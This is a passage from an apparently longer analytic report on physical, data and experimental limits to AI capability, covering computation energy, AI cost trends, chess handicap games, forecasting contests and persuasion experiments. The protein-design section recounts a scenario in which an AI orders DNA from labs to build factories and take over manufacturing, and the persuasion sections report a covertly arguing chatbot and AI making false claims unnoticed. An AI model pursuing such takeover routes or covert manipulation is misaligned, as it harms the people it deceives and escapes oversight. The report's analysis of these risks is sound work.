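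After the November results, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz. Such a proof would establish that every fast route planner fails on some maps. Planners could still find routes through tens of thousands of real places. The proof also wouldn't by itself show that any encryption is secure, because a code has to be hard to break with almost every key, not only in the worst case. A proof that P = NP could also change little at first. If the resulting method took n¹⁰⁰ steps, a problem of size ten would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps, and people would keep using their existing programs.

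## Energy, data and experiments as limits

Complexity theory counts steps, but a real machine also needs energy for each step, and it may have to wait for facts that no calculation can supply. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that one kind of step, erasing a bit, requires a minimum amount of energy.

### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Suppose a box contains a single gas molecule, and a partition keeps it in the left half to store a 0 or in the right half to store a 1. Erasing the bit means leaving the molecule in the left half, wherever it started. A machine that doesn't know the stored value can take out the partition and slide a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. A molecule at temperature T in a volume V pushes back with a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work while the volume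 halves gives:

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit at room temperature, about 300 kelvin, releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. No mechanism can release less, because erasure turns the bit's two possible states into one. This lowers its entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much.

Only erasure has this minimum. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil gives the example of adding two n-bit numbers and keeping only the sum, which erases about n bits. A machine that also kept one of the two numbers could recover the other from the sum, so it would erase nothing. A fully reversible computer could in principle use far less energy, but today's chips aren't reversible.

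The brain runs on about 20 watts, the figure Yudkowsky uses in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. At body temperature, that much power can erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, estimates in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations in 30 years, or roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ a second. On that estimate, each operation uses between 650,000 and 65 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, or about 240 million times the minimum per operation. The real gaps are smaller, because one operation involves many bits.

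Seth Lloyd of MIT worked out a much more distant limit in 2000. A theorem of quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to passing through at most 4E/h distinct states a second, where h is Planck's constant. A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (by E = mc²), so it can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. That is more than 10³⁵ times what a kilogram of present hardware manages. To reach the limit, a machine would have to turn its entire mass into energy for computing, which would make it more like a nuclear explosion than an ordinary computer.

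Even that machine would be of little help with an exponentially hard problem. If it could test one setting per operation, it would need 59 years to try every setting of a combination lock with 60 dials of ten digits each, and about 590 billion years for a lock with 70.

### How efficient is the brain?

In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain was about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. His evidence was that neurons pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre to recover from a single spike. If he is right, engineers could keep making hardware more efficient long after it matched the brain.

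Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the ions are necessary. He says that a bit given only Landauer's minimum energy is useless, because heat would flip it almost half the time. An error rate of 1% takes about five times the minimum energy, and a reliable bit takes about 50 times. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles a nanometre long, each of which must use the energy for a bit again as the signal passes, so a reliable signal takes about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per millimetre. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength. Doing this to 8-bit precision with a fluctuating current takes about 100,000 charged particles, which is close to the number of ions that biologists estimate.

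He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size. If so, an AI that matched the brain would have little room left for the sudden leap in ability that Yudkowsky predicts.

DaemonicSigil disputed all three steps of Cannell's argument. A machine can recover part of the energy that holds a bit in place, so reliability need not take 50 times the minimum energy. A synapse's multiplication could be done digitally, with a thermodynamic minimum nearly 20,000 times lower than Cannell's figure. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

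Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. This is a large concession because, unlike a law of thermodynamics, a limit on conventional computers applies only until someone builds another kind.

The energy lost in chip wires was also disputed. Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both. Because the energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, the wires lose about 500,000 times more than necessary. Byrnes lists several possible fixes, such as a tiny voltage converter at every transistor. He thinks some are physically sound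 but doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

Another critic, spxtr, tested Cannell's bound on a commercially available cable. A one-watt signal loses 0.906 watts over 100 metres of it, and the cable can carry at most about 160 billion bits a second. This is a loss of 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of even the 10 femtojoules that Cannell allowed for less reliable signals. The cable is nearly 3 cm thick, too thick to use inside a chip, but it shows that not every ordinary wire must lose as much as Cannell claimed.

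Both critics won a share of a prize for the best technical arguments about Cannell's claims. The organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's perspective, reports in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the debate left him much more sceptical, though he still finds many of the points about design trade-offs sensible. That seems fair, since Byrnes's own estimate for ordinary wires is close to Cannell's. Cannell may therefore be roughly right about the chips people now make, but for the wrong reason.

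### Power, speed and copies

Byrnes also thought that the dispute made no difference to the risk from AI, and simple arithmetic supports him. If a machine as capable as a person used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, or 20 kilowatts, its electricity would cost two dollars an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. A one-gigawatt data centre could run 50,000 of these machines. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and get its energy from food, but a commenter under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* points out that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory.

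Cannell answered similar objections in 2023 by pointing to the supply of chips. Nvidia did not yet make a million high-end processors a year, and he thought that even a tenfold increase would take time, which turned out to be about three years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reports in *Our latest work* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, with the combined computing power of two million H100s.

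A machine could think faster than a brain without being more energy-efficient, if somebody could build and cool it. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while chips switch about a billion times. Cannell argues that brains run slowly to save energy, because power use rises in proportion to speed. By his figures, a machine built like a brain but running 1,000 times faster would need about 10 kilowatts. It would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, using the same energy per thought.

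Existing chips are better at running many minds at once than at running one mind fast. Cannell estimated that a brain-sized network would fill the memory of about 1,000 graphics processors from 2021. Those processors could run 1,000 copies at once, each at roughly human speed. Copying a trained network takes as long as copying its files, while a human expert takes more than 20 years to grow up and study. Memory is also becoming less of a constraint. Epoch AI found that the capacity of AI chips to run agents, which depends on memory and on communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

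### The falling price of AI performance

The computing power and energy needed for a given result also depend on software, which comparisons with the brain leave out. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that the brain's computing power is as poor a guide to what an AI needs as the brain's 20-watt power consumption, because brains and AIs use their resources so differently. He expected the hardware requirement to fall every year as people learned more about building AI.

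Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price for AI to reach a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

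The rate of decline varies considerably around the average. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only seven- to tenfold for games. They also fell fastest when a level of performance was new, at about 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for each new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another.

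Some of the drop may reflect investors' willingness to cover losses, as one reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected. Another reader expected the price of finished work to fall more slowly, because it includes failed attempts and paying someone to check the result. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its capability index, on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, which gives the second objection some support.

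If the trend depended only on hardware, physics would eventually stop it. Cutting energy per operation 13-fold a year would use up the H100's factor of 240 million in about seven and a half years. But Roodman and Bye found that the price of computing falls far more slowly than the price of AI performance, so much of the gain probably comes from models that need less computation. Nobody knows the minimum computation needed for a PhD-level science answer, so we can't calculate how long the trend can continue.

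### What a few observations can reveal

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is about how little data a fast mind might need. In a world where the average IQ would be 140 on today's scale, the stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that encodes pictures from a universe outside. The inhabitants of that universe think far more slowly than people do, so humanity has a long time to study each picture and works out their physics before they have noticed much.

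The moral, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, is that Einstein used evidence better than other physicists but was still extremely inefficient in absolute terms. A large enough team could get something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame.

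A picture of an apple with a million pixels in 256 shades of grey holds eight million bits, and a few thousand would be enough to write down Newton's law of gravity. The law is hard to infer from the picture because most of the bits describe the apple's skin and the wall behind it, and many theories fit the few that are relevant to gravity.

Suppose the frames are a tenth of a second apart and the apple has fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 cm. A distance of 490t² cm fits perfectly, where t is the time in seconds. So does

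490t² + ct(t − 0.1)(t − 0.2)

for any number c, because the extra term is zero at all three moments. If c is 1,000, the two formulas differ by 6 cm in the fourth frame, which would settle the matter between them. But someone can always write another term that vanishes at all four.

The usual answer is to prefer simple theories, for instance by halving a theory's initial probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. The extra term then counts against its formula from the start. This explains how a mind could guess the law of falling from very little data, but it doesn't help much in choosing between Newton's and Einstein's theories. Relativity alters a 20 cm fall by less than one part in a billion, or less than about the width of an atom. A webcam pixel covers perhaps a millimetre, so the frames can't favour either theory. Einstein's theory had support from a small, steady drift in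 Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had found in records going back more than a century.

Favouring simple explanations also works much better for discovering laws than for working out accidents of history. The human genome contains about six billion bits, produced by billions of years of chance and selection, and no short formula can generate them. A mind that had deduced all of physics from a falling apple would still have to read the genome, and then find out what a new drug does to the liver.

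AI systems have so far learned their abilities from more data than people use. Cannell estimates in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that GPT-3 trained on about 50 human lifetimes of experience, and that GPT-4 may have trained on 1,000. The story is about an ideal reasoner, so these estimates don't refute it. A model that has already absorbed the scientific literature also needs fewer new observations than one that starts with a webcam, and it could choose measurements for which the remaining theories predict different results.

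### The speed of the outside world

Choosing a measurement is quick, but making it may not be. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dealt with this in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which imagines millions of AI systems that are each cleverer than a Nobel prizewinner and work many times faster than a person. Amodei asks how much additional intelligence would achieve when something else is scarce, and lists what that might be:

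- Cells divide and animals grow at their own pace, and so does much of what happens in engineering and in dealings between people.
- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but an accelerator takes years to build.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People set constraints, for example through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits.
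- Physical laws fix such things as the speed of light and the energy needed to erase a bit.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits in time, though not around physical laws. For example, a researcher might use cells in a dish instead of animals, or invent a better instrument. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, about a tenfold speed-up.

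Suppose a project takes ten years, four of which are spent waiting for experiments. If AI made all the thinking instant, the project would still take four years, so it would be only 2.5 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would also require cutting the experiments to one year. Amodei's forecast therefore depends much more on fewer or faster experiments than on faster thought.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that experiments and other physical parts of research will advance proportionally less than the digital parts for the rest of the decade. It adds that this imbalance would bring strong incentives and more funding to overcome the physical bottlenecks.

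### Simulation and parallel trials

Calculation can replace many of the experiments needed to design a protein, but not all of them. AI models can design new proteins that bind, or stick, to chosen targets. Suppose that 11% of a model's designs bind to their targets in laboratory tests. A protein picked at random would almost never bind to a particular target, so the model greatly reduces the number of proteins that researchers have to test. But 89% of the designs still fail, and researchers can find out which ones only by testing them in the laboratory.

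A low success rate doesn't have to take much time if the laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design independently has an 11% chance of working, 40 designs give a 99% chance that at least one works, and testing them all together takes about as long as testing one. As with repeated attempts by AI agents, the chance is lower if the failures share a cause.

The number of rounds of experiments needed also depends on how the tests are arranged. Suppose a molecular device needs 20 new proteins, each with an 11% chance of working. The chance that the first versions of all 20 work is about 1 in 10¹⁹. A laboratory that tests 40 versions of each protein separately will probably find working versions of nearly all of them in one round, and then only has to test whether they work together.

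The remaining delay comes from rounds of experiments that have to follow one another. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a scenario in which an AI learns to predict protein structures, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. He notes that some laboratories promised results within 72 hours. At that rate, five rounds would take 15 days and 500 would take more than four years, however fast the AI could think. The scenario doesn't specify how many rounds the AI would need, although the speed of its takeover of manufacturing depends on that number. AI has since become good at predicting protein structures, and no such factories have followed, but the programs that do this are specialised, and he had a general intelligence in mind.

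Simulation can remove rounds of experiments where people know the rules and have enough computing power to simulate them. A chess program can play millions of games against itself because the rules of chess fully define the game. Engineers also test wings on a computer before they build one. But a simulated patient shows only the side effects included in the model, and finding the others takes real patients. Some of those effects appear only after years, and recruiting ten times as many patients doesn't make them appear sooner.

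Researchers can sometimes speed up the experiment itself. Plant breeders who keep wheat under lamps for 22 hours a day can grow up to six generations a year, compared with two or three in an ordinary greenhouse. This speeds up breeding by a factor of two or three, but no known lighting method makes wheat grow a thousand times faster.

Research on AI itself avoids most of these delays, because its experiments run on computers. The number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, but a company can buy more chips. An AI doing this research must still wait three months for a three-month training run, unless it can learn the same thing from a smaller run.

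## How much advantage better optimisation has bought

Contests between machines and skilled people help show how far human performance falls below the limits set by energy, data and experiments. Knowing the limits isn't enough to work this out. If a machine beats the best human, that human had not reached the limits. A tie proves much less, since both sides could be close to the limits or far below them.

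Such contests also bear on two predictions. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the Harvard computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as plans reach further ahead, because uncertainty grows until complicated forecasts are hardly better than simple ones. They therefore expected an AI with long-term goals to have little advantage at long-range strategy over people who use AI tools for shorter tasks.

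In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly people who work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They thought people were already close to the irreducible error at both tasks, meaning the error that even the most skilled forecaster or persuader would make because the outcome is partly random.

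### Chess with pieces missing

Programs beat every human at ordinary chess, so it is hard to tell from ordinary games how large their advantage is. Handicap games measure it better. If a program starts without a rook and still scores half the points, its extra skill is worth about a rook against that opponent. Such results are also relevant to how far skill could make up for a lack of resources, since a new AI would start with far fewer resources than humanity has.

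Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program built around a neural network. People can play against versions of it that start with pieces missing on the website Lichess, where these versions had played over a million games by December 2025. The table gives results from Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from a post by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the project (*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). A time limit of "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

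| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time limit | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 3 min + 2 s | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 17 strong players in Jerusalem | 90 min + 30 s | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
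| Queen, in return for a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet (very fast) | Drew the match |

Nakamura is one of the best fast players in the world, and he had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference.

Leela's results depend heavily on how long the human has to think. Leela moves quickly whatever the time limit, as *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out, so a longer limit mostly helps the human. Without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the blitz games against top grandmasters, but only like one rated 2321 in the slower games in Jerusalem. (On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.) In a 60-move game, the longer limit gives each player 120 minutes instead of five, or 24 times as long, so Leela's performance rating fell by about 130 points for each doubling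 of the human's time. This is a rough estimate, because the opponents in Jerusalem were much weaker, and many were young players who were probably better than their ratings.

In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. With three minutes each and no added time, Leela scored over 86% against strong players in about 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that limit. Only Xiong came out ahead. The runner-up lost 32–25, and nobody else came close. Players who beat Leela needed more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second per move was a real help. Kaufman expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every minute or second added.

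Skill can't overcome such a handicap against an opponent who makes no mistakes, because an extra rook is enough to win. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some people lost with an accuracy above 90%. Leela keeps the position complicated until the human makes a mistake, so its advantage shrinks when people have the time or help to avoid mistakes. Even a beginner with an extra queen and a good chess program would win nearly every game, and Kaufman ruled out paying the prize to anyone suspected of using a program.

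Playing well from a losing position also turned out to be a separate skill. An ordinary program chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, so when it is a queen down, it gives little weight to whether a move would confuse a person. Leela's developers trained a special network for handicap games and configured it for weaker opponents.

In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the version that plays without a queen at about 1800 on Lichess's rapid scale. A later survey, which Kaufman cites in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, found that a person needed a blitz rating of 2767 to break even with it when Leela moved first, and 2607 when the human did. Lichess rates rapid and blitz games separately, so subtracting one figure from another would not give an accurate measure of the improvement. Still, the program clearly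 became much better at beating people, years after chess programs had overtaken the world champion.

### Forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) compares AI systems with people on real questions about science, health, geopolitics and other subjects. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so a model can't have memorised them. In February, Metaculus projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

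The latest round almost ended in a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The table gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
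| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus bases these scores on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the bots gave that outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.25% less. The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. However, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best bots have caught up.

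AI systems have done better in open tournaments. They took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecaster who works with one of the AI companies argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with skilled people on its ForecastBench test, but according to the same essay, this meant only that the difference between them was not statistically significant.

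Profits from betting are another kind of evidence. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a start-up founder whose AI turned $35 into about $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Someone who keeps staking everything on fair bets has about one chance in 57,000 of doing this. But if a million customers bet this way, about 17 would succeed by luck, and the founder's return was only the sixth best in Kalshi's history. Another company's AI made a more ordinary profit of 6% on $100,000 between June and September. A long record of such profits would be better evidence, because it would show that the market's forecasts contained avoidable errors.

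### How much forecasting error is unavoidable?

None of these contests gives an estimate of the irreducible error, which would be hard to estimate. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer. Always saying 50% scores 0.5. If the true chance of an event is p, the best possible forecaster scores 2p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.32 when p is 80%. But an election happens only once, so nobody can observe p to calculate this minimum.

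Any score a forecaster achieves puts an approximate upper limit on the irreducible error for those questions. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes results from a forecasting project led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In its first year, the best participants, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37, so at least 0.12 of the others' error was avoidable. In the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.07, which is what a perfect forecaster would average if every event had one outcome that was about 96% likely. Some of that improvement may have come from easier questions.

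Comparing two equally good forecasting teams can also reveal avoidable error. Suppose one team gives an event a 60% chance and the other gives it 80%. Whether or not the event happens, the Brier score of their average forecast, 70%, is 0.02 better than the average of their two scores. If equally good teams often disagree, they can't both be at the limit of accuracy, because combining their forecasts would beat either alone. Metaculus notes that AI and people still diverge on some questions, so there is probably at least a little room for improvement.

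Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since AI has not meaningfully outperformed a trained team. But the team's lead has almost vanished in about a year, and the questions cover much more than geopolitics. Parity doesn't confirm their explanation that people are near the limit. Several more years with the bots' score close to zero would support that explanation, while a lead of ten points would refute it.

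### Sotala's case for more headroom

Sotala accepts that there are limits to prediction but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. He divides expertise into recognising patterns and mentally simulating what will happen next. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's simulations involve only about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory is limited. Computer models can have thousands of variables.

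In one of Klein's cases, a professor forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. The professor considered only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, and got much of the forecast right. Less expert people could name only two of these factors and ran no simulation. The professor's main mistake was to believe the government's plans for closing unproductive factories, because the government acted more cautiously than it had promised. Someone with an explicit model could add this caution as another variable next time.

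Tetlock's superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. The superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors, so Sotala infers that a modest improvement in someone's model can bring a large gain in foresight.

This makes it plausible that people are some way below the limit. However, if the superforecasters considered few extra factors, much of their advantage must have come from something else, and a machine might not gain the same advantage by adding variables. Each new variable also needs an estimate, which may be wrong.

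The results from 2026 leave open whether AIs can forecast much better than people. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines*, an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take the essay's author a week. One company's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. Yet even with this advantage, agents have only matched the best human forecasters. If this is because their judgement is still worse, they could go well past people once it improves, but if it is because further research adds little, they are probably near the limit of forecasting accuracy.

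Learning to forecast also requires feedback. Sotala cites Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had disagreed about how far to trust experts but agreed that long-term political forecasts have almost no validity. Tetlock found that accuracy falls towards chance for events three to five years away. An AI has to wait five years to check a new five-year forecast, just as people do. But its developers can restrict it to the information available at some past date and let it forecast events that have since happened. They can repeat this as often as they like, although there is only one history to practise on. People can't practise this way because they can't forget what happened.

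### Persuasion in the laboratory

In the largest test of AI persuasion against experts, AI was much more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

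Most of the human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The table gives the shift in opinion compared with the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
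| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers among 1,154 people in a tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them how far each of their conversations had shifted opinion and what the AI would have written at any point. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments outperformed AI once Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for luck.

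The AI's advantage seems to have come from how fast it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

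In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 7 pence.

The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

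### Persuasion outside the laboratory

A persuader needs an opportunity to persuade, and the participants in these experiments had agreed to provide one. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens without a guaranteed opportunity. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

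Eight weeks of covert argument shifted answers to a yes-or-no question about the policy by 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation shifted them by 21. On a finer measure of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten times the effect. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into a debate. But people probably don't often mention economic policy when they want help with an email, so the result doesn't show that covert argument is weak when it happens. A chatbot that steered people towards particular products would get many more chances.

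Political campaigns have the same difficulty. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that language models persuade better than standard campaign advertisements. But CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that one Democratic firm sent over three million AI-assisted texts before the 2026 midterm elections and got about 35,000 conversations. If each conversation were as effective as the open ones in the chatbot experiment, the firm would have changed about one mind for every 400 texts, and many of those people would probably have changed back within months.

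Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and Republicans then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence about conversational AI, because the money went on advertisements, many of them absurd or obviously fake. It is also unclear how Republicans would have done without them. Experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* say that some foreign interference may not have come to light yet, though the operations found so far struggled to reach real voters.

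Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion remains untested as they worded it, because none of these experiments asked people to act against their self-interest. People lose nothing by changing a survey answer. The 2025 essay had also criticised an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly, and that objection applies even more to £1. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception. Getting people to harm themselves would probably take more manipulation.

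Their explanation has done worse than their prediction. In 14-minute text conversations, an AI shifted opinion 50% more than champion debaters did, so the debaters were not close to the limit of what anyone can achieve in that format.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan argue instead that AI's effects will depend less on what it can do than on how quickly people and organisations change. They describe AI as transformative and expect rapid progress to continue, but they also see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The evidence on persuasion fits their argument better than a ceiling on ability. The AI was more persuasive than the experts, but its influence depended on whether anybody would talk to it.

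### Does the advantage last over longer plans?

Barak and Edelman claim that an advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues offers some support, since the AI's lead over people fell from 5.6 points to 1.5 within months, though the AI's effect kept at least as large a share of its initial size as people's did. Forecasting results also fit the claim at long horizons, because nobody can have an advantage five years ahead if nobody can do better than chance there. But the superforecasters could predict about three times as far ahead as other participants before their accuracy fell to chance, so skill can still be valuable over a year.

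In chess, by contrast, a longer game gives the stronger player more opportunities. Leela starts a rook down and gradually wins the material back as its opponent makes small errors. As with the pinball, feedback after every move removes the need for a long forecast. Barak and Edelman's argument from uncertainty is therefore strongest for plans that nobody can correct along the way.

Barak and Edelman had in mind a comparison between an AI and people who have AI tools of their own, and none of these contests made it. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that the human persuaders couldn't send AI-written text. Debaters who could have pasted in the AI's replies would presumably have matched it. A chess player with an extra rook and a program to consult would do much better than match an AI opponent. These examples favour Barak and Edelman, but a human who only passes on an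 AI's moves isn't contributing any strategy. A proper test would give both sides equally good tools and a task lasting months, such as running competing businesses, and measure whether replacing the human manager with an AI made any difference.

### From contests to a whole society

Chess players see the entire board and agree on the rules and on what counts as winning, and Leela's networks have learned from an enormous number of games. Someone trying to steer a society, by contrast, has to act on incomplete and outdated information, and can't replay an election to see what a different speech would have changed. Other people can form alliances against them or change the rules. They could also switch off an AI's computer, whereas Xiong had to beat Leela at chess to win the prize.

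Steering a society also requires several abilities at once, and AI's abilities are uneven. A ten-stage plan with a 90% chance of success at each stage succeeds only about 35% of the time if the planner can't recover from a failure. An AI that beats every human at one stage may still fail at another.

In other respects, contests understate what an AI could do. They usually match one machine against one person, but a single AI system can hold thousands of conversations a day, while a canvasser can talk to only one voter at a time. The rules also forbid most of the ways people get what they want in real life, such as paying someone, threatening them or reading their messages. And the results go out of date quickly, as this year's advances in mathematics and the bots' progress in forecasting show.

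A small advantage can have a large effect on a society, but only if the other side lacks it. Suppose voters are evenly split between two parties, and one party's AI talks to a tenth of them and wins over one in 20 of the opposing supporters it reaches. That party then wins by half a percentage point. If the other party uses the same AI equally well, the gains cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the companies that supply the AI, since they can decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

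## What the limits imply for catastrophic risk

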